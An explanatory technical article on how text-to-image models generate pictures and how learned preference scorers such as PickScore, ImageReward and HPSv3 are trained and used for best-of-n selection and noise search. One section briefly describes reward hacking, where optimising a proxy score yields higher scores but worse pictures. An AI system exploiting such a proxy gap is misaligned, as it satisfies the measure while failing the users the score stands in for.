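# Selecting and refining generated images with a learned preference scorer

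## How a text-to-image model turns noise into a picture

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Each run starts from new random numbers, so one prompt can produce many different pictures, some better than others. Many systems therefore add a second network, a scorer (also called a reward model or verifier in research papers), which takes a picture and its prompt and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the picture. The system can then make many pictures and keep the one with the highest score, or revise a single picture over several rounds. Both methods work at inference time, when the system is making a picture for a user, and leave the weights of the image generator (the base model) unchanged.

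In an invented example, a user asks for "a red bicycle against a stone wall after rain". The system makes four candidates, the scorer gives them 21.4, 21.9, 22.3 and 23.0, and the system delivers the fourth. It shows the bicycle and a sharp wall, but the red is unnaturally bright, the wet stones are tinted blue and orange, and the shadows are solid black. Most people would choose the third. Real systems also select pictures like this. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced a newer scorer, reports tests in which repeated selection with an older one, PickScore, produced pictures with oversaturated colours.

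### Removing noise step by step

Two designs dominate current text-to-image models, diffusion and flow matching, and Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, set out their formulas side by side. In both, developers take a training picture z₀, draw random noise ε of the same size, mix the two, and train a network to work out from the mixture what went into it. A diffusion model uses the mixture

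zₜ = √αₜ · z₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε,

where αₜ falls from 1 (all picture) to 0 (all noise), and its network learns to predict ε. A flow model mixes along a straight line,

zₜ = (1 − σₜ) · z₀ + σₜ · ε,

and its network learns to predict the velocity v = ε − z₀, the rate at which the mixture changes as σₜ grows. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, two prominent model families with downloadable weights, are flow models.

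To generate an image, a procedure called a sampler reverses the mixing. It begins with pure noise, called the starting noise, and feeds it to the network. It uses the network's prediction to remove a little of the noise, then repeats with the result until no noise remains.

For example, suppose one picture value is 0.8, the noise value is −1.2 and σ is 0.5. The mixture is then −0.2 and the velocity is −2.0. Lowering σ to 0.4 changes the mixture by (−0.1) × (−2.0) = 0.2, bringing it to 0.0, which is exactly what the mixing formula gives at σ = 0.4. The sampler could also lower σ from 0.5 to 0 in one step, which gives −0.2 − 0.5 × (−2.0) = 0.8, the clean value.

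The jump to an estimate of the clean picture, ẑ₀, is possible at any step in both flow and diffusion models. For a flow model, ẑ₀ = zₜ − σₜ · v; for a diffusion model with noise prediction ε̂, ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ. In the example, the jump was perfect because the velocity was exact. A real network has to work from the mixture alone, and many pictures are compatible with a very noisy mixture. Since training penalises squared error, the network's best answer is an average over them. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022) shows that at high noise even the ideal output approaches the average of the training pictures, which looks like a blur.

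Samplers therefore take many small steps, and the estimate sharpens along the way. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) gives defaults of 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev. Developers can also train a "few-step" model to reproduce the result of the long process in one to four steps.

### The latent space and the prompt

Most of these models denoise a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents a picture in compressed form, rather than the picture's pixels. The z₀ in the formulas is a latent. The autoencoder that converts between pixels and latents has two networks, an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into a picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed this arrangement to save computation. Developers train the autoencoder once.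 The denoising network then works only on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end.

A picture of 512 × 512 pixels may become a grid of 64 × 64 cells, as in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025). With four numbers (channels) per cell, the latent holds 16,384 numbers, a 48th of the picture's 786,432 colour values. Newer autoencoders compress less, and Santamaria and colleagues compare ones with between 4 and 32 channels. They also show that the channels encode colour rather directly. Adding the same small constant to one channel in every cell shifts the decoded picture's colours without changing its content, while a larger constant also begins to alter edges and textures.

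The network conditions its prediction on the prompt. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers combine these vectors into the network's internal calculations, with different weights for each position in the latent. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use a transformer instead, but the prompt c still influences every step. The system draws the starting noise independently of the prompt.

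### From one noise to one picture

For the small latent above, the starting noise consists of 16,384 independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Whether these draws settle the picture depends on the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote a single update rule for diffusion models that covers both possibilities:

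zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − sₜ²) · ε̂ + sₜ · (new noise).

The rule combines the estimated clean picture, some of the predicted noise, and some fresh random numbers to make the next, slightly cleaner mixture. If sₜ is 0, the rule adds no fresh random numbers, so the only randomness is in the starting noise. Since the network always returns the same output for the same input, the same starting noise, prompt, and settings then produce the same picture. Papers call this method an ODE sampler because it solves an ordinary differential equation in small steps.

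If sₜ is greater than 0, the sampler is stochastic (an SDE sampler, after "stochastic differential equation"), so two runs from the same starting noise drift apart. The trained network is the same whether or not sₜ is 0. Flow models come with a deterministic sampler, but researchers can convert it into a stochastic one. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) explains that the converted sampler adds noise during sampling and, in theory, keeps the same distribution at every noise level.

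Every step of a sampler introduces a small error. Karras and colleagues explain that adding a little fresh noise and denoising again corrects some of the earlier errors, because it pulls the mixture of image and noise back towards what is typical at that noise level. The correction is also approximate, so they set the amount of noise by trial and error.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that a stochastic sampler, like a deterministic one, is a fixed mapping from noise to picture if you count the noise added along the way as well as the starting noise. With either sampler, then, looking for a better picture amounts to looking for better noise.

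The search for better starting noise has to stay within a limited range. If the 16,384 draws are treated as the coordinates of a vector, its length is almost always close to 128, the square root of 16,384. A vector of length 150 is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the base model started from in training. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) warns that the base model may return unwanted pictures once the noise has left its usual range.

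### Classifier-free guidance

Samplers usually strengthen the effect of the prompt by a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random for a share of the examples, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without it. At each step the sampler runs the network both ways and exaggerates the difference. For a flow model:

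v(guided) = v(no prompt) + ω · [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)].

The number ω is the guidance scale. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 the sampler moves past that prediction, further from the prediction without the prompt. Suppose the network predicts 0.6 without the prompt and 1.0 with it. A scale of 3.5, the default that Ziv and Sharif list for Stable Diffusion 3.5, gives 0.6 + 3.5 × 0.4 = 2.0, well above both predictions. Papers define the scale differently. Ho and Salimans use a strength w equal to ω − 1, so w = 0 means no guidance.

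Stronger guidance makes each picture match the condition more closely but reduces variety across pictures. It can also saturate colours, even without a scorer.

The odd name refers to an older technique, classifier guidance, which relies on a separate image classifier. At each step the sampler computes the classifier's gradient, the small change to the picture that would most increase the probability of the wanted label, and moves that way. The result approximates a draw from

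p(z | c) · p(c | z)^w,

the base model's own distribution reweighted towards pictures to which the classifier assigns the right label with confidence. This is an early example of a tilted distribution. Ho and Salimans saw a problem in it. Following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, a change computed to mislead a classifier, so good marks on classifier-based measures of quality might come from the attack. Their method needs no outside network and escapes the objection. A preference scorer that steers the sampler by its gradient is an outside network again, and the objection applies to it too.

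### What a picture costs

Running the denoising network takes up almost all the computation. Researchers therefore count function evaluations, the number of passes through that network. A simple sampler needs one pass per step. For 96 candidates at 30 steps each, the count is

96 × 30 = 2,880 function evaluations,

a search budget that Ma and colleagues use with FLUX Dev. Other settings change the sum. Guidance in its original form needs two passes per step, which brings the total to 5,760. FLUX Dev avoids this because its developers trained it to take the guidance scale as an input and return the guided prediction in one pass. Heun's method, a more accurate way of taking each step, adds a correcting second evaluation to every step except the last, so that 30 steps cost 59 evaluations and 96 unguided candidates cost 5,664.

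The count leaves out the 96 passes through the decoder and the 96 through the scorer. It also does not allow a fair comparison between a small base model and a large one, so Ma and colleagues estimate arithmetic operations for that comparison instead.

Spending the same 2,880 evaluations on 2,880 steps for a single picture would gain little, because the benefit of extra steps levels off after a few dozen. Extra steps follow the same path more accurately, while new starting noise leads to a different picture.

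### Where a scorer can act

The scorer gives picture x a score r(x, c) under prompt c. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several points in the process where the scorer can be used. The simplest is after the decoder, in a method called best-of-n. The system draws n starting noises, turns each into a finished picture xᵢ, and keeps the one with the highest r(xᵢ, c). Because the scorer plays no part in making the candidates, the winner is always a picture the base model could have produced on its own.

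A scorer can also be used to improve the starting noise. The system makes a picture, scores it, alters the noise and tries again. It may test random variations close to the best noise so far, as in one of the methods of Ma and colleagues. Or it may follow the gradient of the score, which it computes backwards through the scorer, the decoder and the base model. Eyring and colleagues do this with one-step models, where the backward path is short. The weights stay fixed, but the search can reach noise that random drawing would almost never produce.

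The scorer can also be used during denoising. Most scorers are designed for clean pictures, so the system computes the estimate ẑ₀ from the half-denoised mixture, decodes it and scores the result. It can then abandon weak candidates early and branch out from strong ones, or it can add the gradient of the score to each step, much as classifier guidance does. Scoring earlier saves more computation, but the estimates are blurrier.

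Fine-tuning uses the same scores to change the base model. Su and colleagues give the usual objective, which is to adjust the weights to maximise the average of r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of pictures has moved from that of a reference model, usually the original. The second term is a regulariser, and β sets its strength. Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, and afterwards each picture takes as much computation as before. Selection at inference time requires extra computation for every picture, 2,880 evaluations in the example where 30 would have produced one. However, it lets the developer replace the scorer without retraining the base model, and a misleading score spoils one picture without changing the generator. Eyring and colleagues add that some fine-tuning runs use fewer than fifty prompts and may not generalise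 to unfamiliar ones. A system can do both by selecting among pictures from a fine-tuned model.

### The score and the quality it stands for

All these methods raise r, which is a proxy for what the user cares about, the quality people would see in the picture. The system has no direct access to that quality while it works. Developers fit the scorer to records of human choices between pictures, so its scores only partly match human judgement. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for exploiting this gap to get high proxy scores with poor performance on the true goal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes the same thing by its symptom, a score that rises while people judge the pictures to be worse. Over-optimisation means raising the score past the point where human-judged quality stops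 improving.

Detecting it takes a second measurement, from people or from a scorer that wasn't used to make the picture. A log of the bicycle request would contain four scores, 21.4, 21.9, 22.3 and 23.0, so the glowing red frame would look like the best result of the run.

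## How a preference scorer is trained and what its number means

To train a scorer, developers gather prompts, generate several pictures for each one, ask people which they prefer, and adjust a network until the preferred picture usually gets the higher score.

### Collecting the choices

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took its data from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the pictures generated from them. An algorithm selected 10,000 dissimilar prompts with four to nine pictures each. Paid annotators rated every picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the pictures for each prompt. A ranking of k pictures contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so nine pictures give up to 36 comparisons. After two months the team had 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts.

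*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected PickScore's training data through a web app for people who wanted pictures for themselves. The app shows two pictures, the user chooses one or declares a tie, and a new picture replaces the rejected one. The training set holds 583,747 choices from 4,375 users. These users wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while a hired annotator would have to guess.

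For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) went back to hired annotators but changed the prompts and the pictures. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% contain the word "artstation", so the team had ChatGPT rewrite such prompts as plain sentences. Their dataset, HPDv2, contains pictures from nine generators and a set of ordinary photographs, whereas earlier datasets consisted mainly of pictures from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Of its 798,090 choices, 645,090 were used to train the scorer HPSv2 and the rest form the test set. Five of the nine generators appear only in the test set, which shows how the scorer performs on unfamiliar generators.

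### From a choice to a loss

Nearly all of these scorers learn through a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each picture a single strength and assumes that only the difference between two strengths matters. In the notation of Su and colleagues, if people preferred picture x_w to picture x_l under prompt c, the scorer's predicted probability of that choice is

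P(x_w beats x_l | c) = sigmoid(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = −log P(x_w beats x_l | c).

Xu and colleagues illustrate their scorer with four paintings of an ocean that score 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The top two differ by 0.3, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one is sigmoid(0.3), or 57%. If the annotator did prefer it, the loss is 0.55. The best and worst differ by 2.6, which gives a probability of 93% and a loss of 0.07 if the annotator chose the best. If the annotator chose the worst instead, the loss would be 2.67. Training raises the chosen painting's score relative to the other's, with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of that choice, which is 0.43, 0.07 and 0.93 in these three cases. When the network already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin,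 a careless label therefore changes it far more than a correct label, which hardly changes it.

In the previous section, the fourth bicycle picture, the one with the glowing red frame, scored 0.7 higher than the third. If those scores are on this scale, the scorer predicts that 67% of people would choose the fourth picture over the third. But in the example, most people would choose the third.

Kirstain et al. and Wu et al. write the loss differently, but their form is equivalent for two pictures. For a tie, Kirstain et al. set the target at 50% for each picture, so the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal.

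Su and colleagues call the result a pointwise scorer, which can score one picture without comparing it to another. Pairwise scorers need a second picture. Generative scorers output text, usually a yes or no or a coarse rating instead of a continuous number.

### CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor

Two older measures often appear beside preference scorers, although neither learned from comparisons between pictures. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text. It relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders whose training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The measure takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

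CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

*CLIPScore* (2021) multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read, since this spreads typical values more evenly between 0 and 1. A cosine of 0.30, for example, becomes 0.75. The formula allows values up to 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) points out.

CLIP also tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words, giving little weight to word order, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. A model that does this has similar representations for "a red bicycle against a stone wall" and "a stone bicycle against a red wall".

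The aesthetic predictor does not take the prompt as input. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, trained it on pictures that people had rated individually, including 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site, most with several ratings from 1 to 10. Thoukydidis and hlky, in *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, put the whole training set at around 400,000 pictures. The predictor is a linear formula applied to CLIP's image vector. Some larger networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but LAION kept the linear formula because the team thought its rankings looked best.

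Zhou and colleagues compare the aesthetic predictor and CLIPScore on MJ-Bench, a test set for automatic image judges. When one image in a pair fits the prompt better, the aesthetic predictor scores it higher 52.7% of the time, which is close to guessing, and CLIPScore does so 59.5% of the time. When one image has visible defects, the aesthetic predictor scores the other image higher 92.5% of the time, and CLIPScore does so 68.4% of the time.

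### The main scorers and their accuracy

PickScore and HPSv2 have the same structure as CLIPScore. Both are large versions of CLIP retrained on human choices, so the score is still a similarity between a text vector and an image vector, multiplied by a constant. Retraining PickScore took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. ImageReward uses BLIP, a related network that combines text and image features before a small final network computes the score. With the same training data, a CLIP version reached 63.0% accuracy and the BLIP version 65.1%. *ImageReward* (2023) also reports that the network soon overfitted and freezing 70% of its layers worked best.

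HPSv3 replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a language model that also takes pictures as input. Its developers added pictures from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs, along with choices that users of the commercial generator Midjourney had made for themselves. Hired annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 trial pairs. Then 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair, and the developers trained only on pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%.

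*HPSv3* reports accuracy on four sets of human choices, meaning the percentage of test pairs in which the picture people preferred got the higher score:

| Scorer | Network | Human choices in its dataset | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP | none | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | linear formula on CLIP | none (ratings) | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
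| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't take the prompt as input, beats ImageReward on HPDv2. The annotators of that dataset must therefore have based much of their judgment on the general look of a picture.

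Most of HPSv3's gain comes from its larger network. CLIP trained on the new data reached 63.5% accuracy on the HPDv3 test, below the older HPSv2. Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with two billion parameters and 76.3% with seven billion. A modified loss added the last 0.6 points. With this loss, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each picture's score, and the predicted probability is the sigmoid of the score difference, averaged over both distributions. If the means differ by 2, the ordinary formula gives 88%. The modified one gives about 77% if each standard deviation is 1.5, so the network can make a less confident prediction without moving the two means closer together.

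Later scorers have mostly kept the vision-language design and enlarged the data. *HPSv3++* (2026) adds 212,000 pairs from a recent generator, with separate labels for following the text and for aesthetic quality, and raises accuracy on HPDv3 to 86.7%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a scorer that adds one linear layer to a 27-billion-parameter model and is trained on around five million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. This scorer does not explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt, and its developers measure that separately.

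Using a vision-language model does not guarantee a better scorer. Zhou and colleagues' 4.2-billion-parameter model correctly judges 66.2% of the prompt-matching pairs in MJ-Bench, compared with 70.1% for an update of HPSv2. Their model scores higher only when the count includes ties.

Some newer designs replace the single opaque number. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language model answer 61 yes-or-no questions about a picture, then add up the answers using weights fitted to human choices. *RationalRewards* (2026) presents a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgment, and reports that it is more accurate than every ordinary open scorer on three benchmarks.

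### Human agreement as a ceiling

People often disagree about the same two pictures, which limits the accuracy any scorer can reach. Suppose 80% of people prefer picture A to picture B. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A scorer that always ranks A higher agrees with a random person 80% of the time, and with the majority every time. A scorer can therefore match people's choices more often than a typical person does without being a better judge of pictures.

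Published scorers agree with human choices about as often as people agree with each other. In the ImageReward data, two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs and two researchers on 71.2%, so ImageReward's accuracy of 65.1% is about what a second annotator would achieve. On HPDv2, two people agreed 78.1% of the time, and one person agreed with the averaged ranking of several people 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 falls between the two at 83.3%. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because its 70.5% exceeds the 68.0% of human experts, but they explain that the experts did not know what the original user wanted. Their measure gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8%.

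Agreement also depends heavily on which pictures people compare. Wu and colleagues found 93.1% agreement between annotators on pairs from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 62.1% on pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. People and scorers therefore both get high accuracy on a test set with many pairs in which one picture is clearly better.

Best-of-n compares pictures from a single base model, where such easy pairs are rarer. VisionReward includes a test on 500 pairs of pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. On the pairs that people did not judge equal, accuracy was 55.6% for HPSv2, 56.5% for ImageReward, 57.6% for PickScore and 59.5% for VisionReward itself. With so few pairs, the differences between scorers mean little, but all four scored far closer to chance (50%) than they did on HPDv2.

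Ranking whole generators is easier than ranking individual pictures, because errors on individual pictures partly cancel when scores are averaged. Average HPSv3 scores put 11 generators in nearly the same order as human judges did, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. PickScore reached 0.81. A developer who takes these correlations as the reliability of a single choice between two pictures will expect far too much of the scorer.

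### What the number leaves open

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score does not change the predicted probabilities, so zero has no special meaning, and a negative score does not by itself mean that an image is bad.

Both pictures in a training pair have the same prompt, so the loss also stays the same if we add 5 to every score for bicycle prompts and subtract 3 from every score for portrait prompts. Training therefore doesn't directly make scores for different prompts comparable. For example, pictures from the generator Kolors average 11.79 on HPSv3 for prompts about characters and 9.87 for prompts about design. Kolors may be worse at design, or the scorer may give lower numbers to design prompts, and we can't tell which from the comparisons. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) notes that developers train these scorers on pairs but use them to assign absolute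 scores.

The scale is also a convention. Zhou and colleagues divide the score difference by a constant before applying the sigmoid, and doubling both the constant and the scores would leave every prediction unchanged. Wu and colleagues divide the similarity by a learned constant during training but report it multiplied by 100, so a gap in reported HPSv2 scores converts directly into a win probability only if the learned constant is 0.01. The same set of pictures from a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 averages 0.955 on ImageReward, 0.277 on HPSv2 without the factor of 100, 22.03 on PickScore and 6.56 on the aesthetic predictor.

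Giving each picture a single score also ranks all pictures in one order. If people prefer A to B for its colours, B to C for its composition, and C to A because it follows the prompt, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. Zhou and colleagues offer a version of their scorer that gives each picture a vector instead, which can represent circular preferences like these. They found it predicted preferences better, but they keep an ordinary version for uses that need one score per picture.

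The scorer has learned only from the pictures people compared. In all these datasets, both pictures in a comparison were made for the same prompt, so people's choices provide almost no information about pictures that ignore the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding pictures made for other prompts as bad examples, but accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%, so they left those pictures out. They also noticed that PickScore often selects more attractive pictures than plain CLIP does, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

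The training images also become outdated quickly. HPDv2 contains nothing newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0, and HPSv2's accuracy falls from 83.3% to 65.3% on HPDv3, which has newer generators and better photographs. HPSv2 also gives the same average score to three quite different recent generators, Playground v2.5, Infinity and FLUX Dev. Wu and colleagues list logos and graphic design as missing subjects, and caution that their 57 annotators may have been biased.

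Scorers with different training data can disagree about the same picture. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) used predicted preference scores to choose starting noises for 100 prompts, then used four scorers to compare the resulting pictures with ordinary ones. ImageReward scored the ordinary picture higher more than half the time.

### Lower scores for more detailed pictures

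One such error affects the very pictures that good generators produce. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP or BLIP give too little credit to rich detail, because these networks first learned to match pictures with captions. Their explanation uses information theory. They split the information in a picture v into the part it shares with the text t, written I(v;t), and the part the text does not mention, I(v|t), such as texture and atmosphere. They then approximate the CLIP score as

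I(v;t) / √( I(t) × (I(v;t) + I(v|t)) ).

Suppose the text contains 4 units of information and the picture shows all of them. If the picture also contains 5 units of detail that aren't in the text, the score is 4 / √(4 × 9) = 0.67. With 12 extra units instead of 5, the score falls to 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.50, although the picture matches the text just as well. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since the angle between two learned vectors need not behave like a ratio of information, but it does predict whether the score should rise or fall.

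To test the prediction, the team took 800 prompts and had language models add style and detail while keeping the subject. Six generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX Dev, made pictures from both the plain and the enriched prompts. For all six generators, the pictures from enriched prompts scored lower on average under CLIP, BLIP, ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore, but higher under the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt.

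The drop is consistent but often small. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average PickScore fell from 20.69 to 20.40, which by the Bradley–Terry formula would give the detailed picture a 43% chance of winning. For FLUX Dev, it fell from 22.02 to 21.90, which would give a 47% chance. A bias of this size can change the choice between close candidates, but it rarely decides between two clearly different pictures.

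A second test is harder to interpret. Ba and colleagues took pairs from Pick-a-Pic and added a third picture to each, made by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from an enriched prompt. They labelled this picture the best of the three because of how they had made it, without having a person compare them. ImageReward ranked it above the picture the user had preferred in 58.0% of cases, HPSv2 in 71.6% and PickScore in 75.4%. The team's own scorers, which cap the reward for matching the prompt and score the look of the picture separately, did so in 100%. However, the third picture always came from a newer generator, so a scorer could get a perfect result by recognising that generator's style. On the original pairs, the new scorers matched the user's choice in 64.7% to 66.4% of cases, compared with 74.8% for PickScore.

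Human judgements give the argument some indirect support. Ba and colleagues fine-tuned the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with their scorer for the look of a picture. Ten annotators preferred the resulting model's pictures to those from a version fine-tuned with PickScore in 61.7% of comparisons. The 800-prompt test didn't include human judgements, so it doesn't show whether someone who types a short, plain prompt wants all the extra detail.

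## Best-of-n selection and search over starting noises

Best-of-n, the simplest use of a scorer, generates n images from independent starting noises and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates do not depend on one another, so a system with enough hardware can generate them all at once.

Only the order of the scores matters here, so their arbitrary zero and scale do no harm. Differences between prompts don't matter either, because all the candidates share one prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove for language models that a scorer that ranks every pair correctly is the best possible scorer for best-of-n. In fine-tuning, by contrast, a scorer with a perfect ranking can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together.

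### How selection changes the odds

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the winner. Let F(x) be the share of the base model's pictures for this prompt that score no higher than picture x. All n candidates score no higher than x with probability F(x)ⁿ. If no two pictures tie, it follows that selection multiplies the probability of x by

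n · F(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

With four candidates, a picture with a median score becomes half as likely as without selection (4 × 0.5³), and one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. With 64 candidates, the probability of a picture at the 90th percentile falls to 8% of what it was without selection, while one at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as likely.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. Among winners, log F(x) averages −1/n, so the divergence is

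log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier papers quoted this formula as exact for every scorer. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, because ties lower the true value. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the scorer prefers 1. After many draws the winner is almost always 1, and the divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs, such as images, and proves that it is exact when scores vary continuously and never tie. Most preference scorers come close to that condition, except those that give coarse ratings.

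The best of n images, as ranked by the scorer, scores higher than a new image from the base model with probability n/(n + 1), because the new image is one of n + 1 independent draws that are each equally likely to have the highest score.

A system could instead keep drawing pictures until one passes a fixed score. If a quarter of all pictures pass, this takes four draws on average, as many as best-of-4, and the result beats a fresh picture 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its divergence is 1.39, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4, and in the examples of Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n has the better win rate at equal divergence. A fixed threshold also needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which training on pairs does not provide.

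### The slow growth of the best score

The gap between the highest score and the average depends on how widely scores vary for the prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for four draws and 1.42 for eight, according to a table from the University of Washington. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which comes to 1.77 standard deviations for 16 draws and 2.34 for 64.

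| n | Winner's average percentile | Divergence | Expected score gain (standard deviations) | Mroueh's upper limit on the gain | Quality gain at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 94.1 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 98.5 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 1.17 |
| 96 | 99.0 | 3.57 | 2.49 | 2.67 | 1.24 |

Going from 4 to 16 candidates raises the expected best score by 0.74 standard deviations for 12 extra images, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by 0.57 for 48 extra images. Even with a thousand candidates, the expected best score is only 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

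Mroueh proves that the limit in the fifth column, σ · √(2 × divergence), applies to any method's gain in average score, provided high scores are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Best-of-n already comes within a tenth of that limit, so a method that achieves much higher scores must move further from the base model, unless very high scores are more common than the bell curve implies.

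### How much of the gain is quality

If quality, meaning people's average judgement, also follows a bell curve and has correlation ρ with the score, the winner's expected lead in quality is ρ times its lead in score. At a correlation of 0.5, best-of-64 raises the score by 2.34 standard deviations and quality by 1.17. The other half of the lead in score is scoring error that favoured the winner by chance. With a perfect scorer, best-of-5 would raise quality by 1.16 standard deviations.

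Success rates measured with the scorer will also be much higher than those measured by people. The top-scoring picture of 64 scores higher than a fresh picture 98.5% of the time, but it is actually better about 81% of the time, and roughly one winner in ten is worse than the base model's average picture.

A correlation of 0.5 is probably too high for some scorers. Under the same assumptions, a scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67% when ρ is 0.5. In the VisionReward test, PickScore ranked 57.6% of pairs from a single generator correctly, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 and a gain of 0.55 standard deviations from 64 candidates. But some of the disagreement in that test comes from inconsistent human labels, so PickScore's correlation with average opinion may be higher.

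The calculation also assumes that score and quality are related in the same way at the top of the range as in the middle. If error accounts for more of the highest scores, extra candidates can leave quality unchanged or reduce it.

### Three search algorithms

Ma and colleagues compare three algorithms for finding good starting noise. The first, random search, is the same as best-of-n selection, and they tried it with up to 256 candidates.

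Ma and colleagues' second algorithm, zero-order search, starts from one random noise, the pivot. It draws N new noises at a fixed distance λ from the pivot, turns each into a finished picture and scores it. The noise behind the highest-scoring picture becomes the next pivot, and the process repeats. A larger λ moves the search faster through the space of noises. "Zero-order" means the algorithm uses scores but no gradients. They also tested a version with gradients on a small model and found no significant advantage at roughly equal computation. Other methods that improve on earlier candidates, such as evolutionary search, need no gradients either.

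The third algorithm, search over paths, makes its choices during denoising:

1. Draw N starting noises and run the sampler on each until it reaches a chosen noise level.
2. Make M copies of each half-finished picture and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Denoise every copy by slightly more than the noise just added. In the reported settings, each round adds 0.78 units of noise and removes 0.81.
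4. Estimate the clean picture from each copy with one more denoising step, score the estimates and keep the best N copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains, then choose the best of the N finished pictures.

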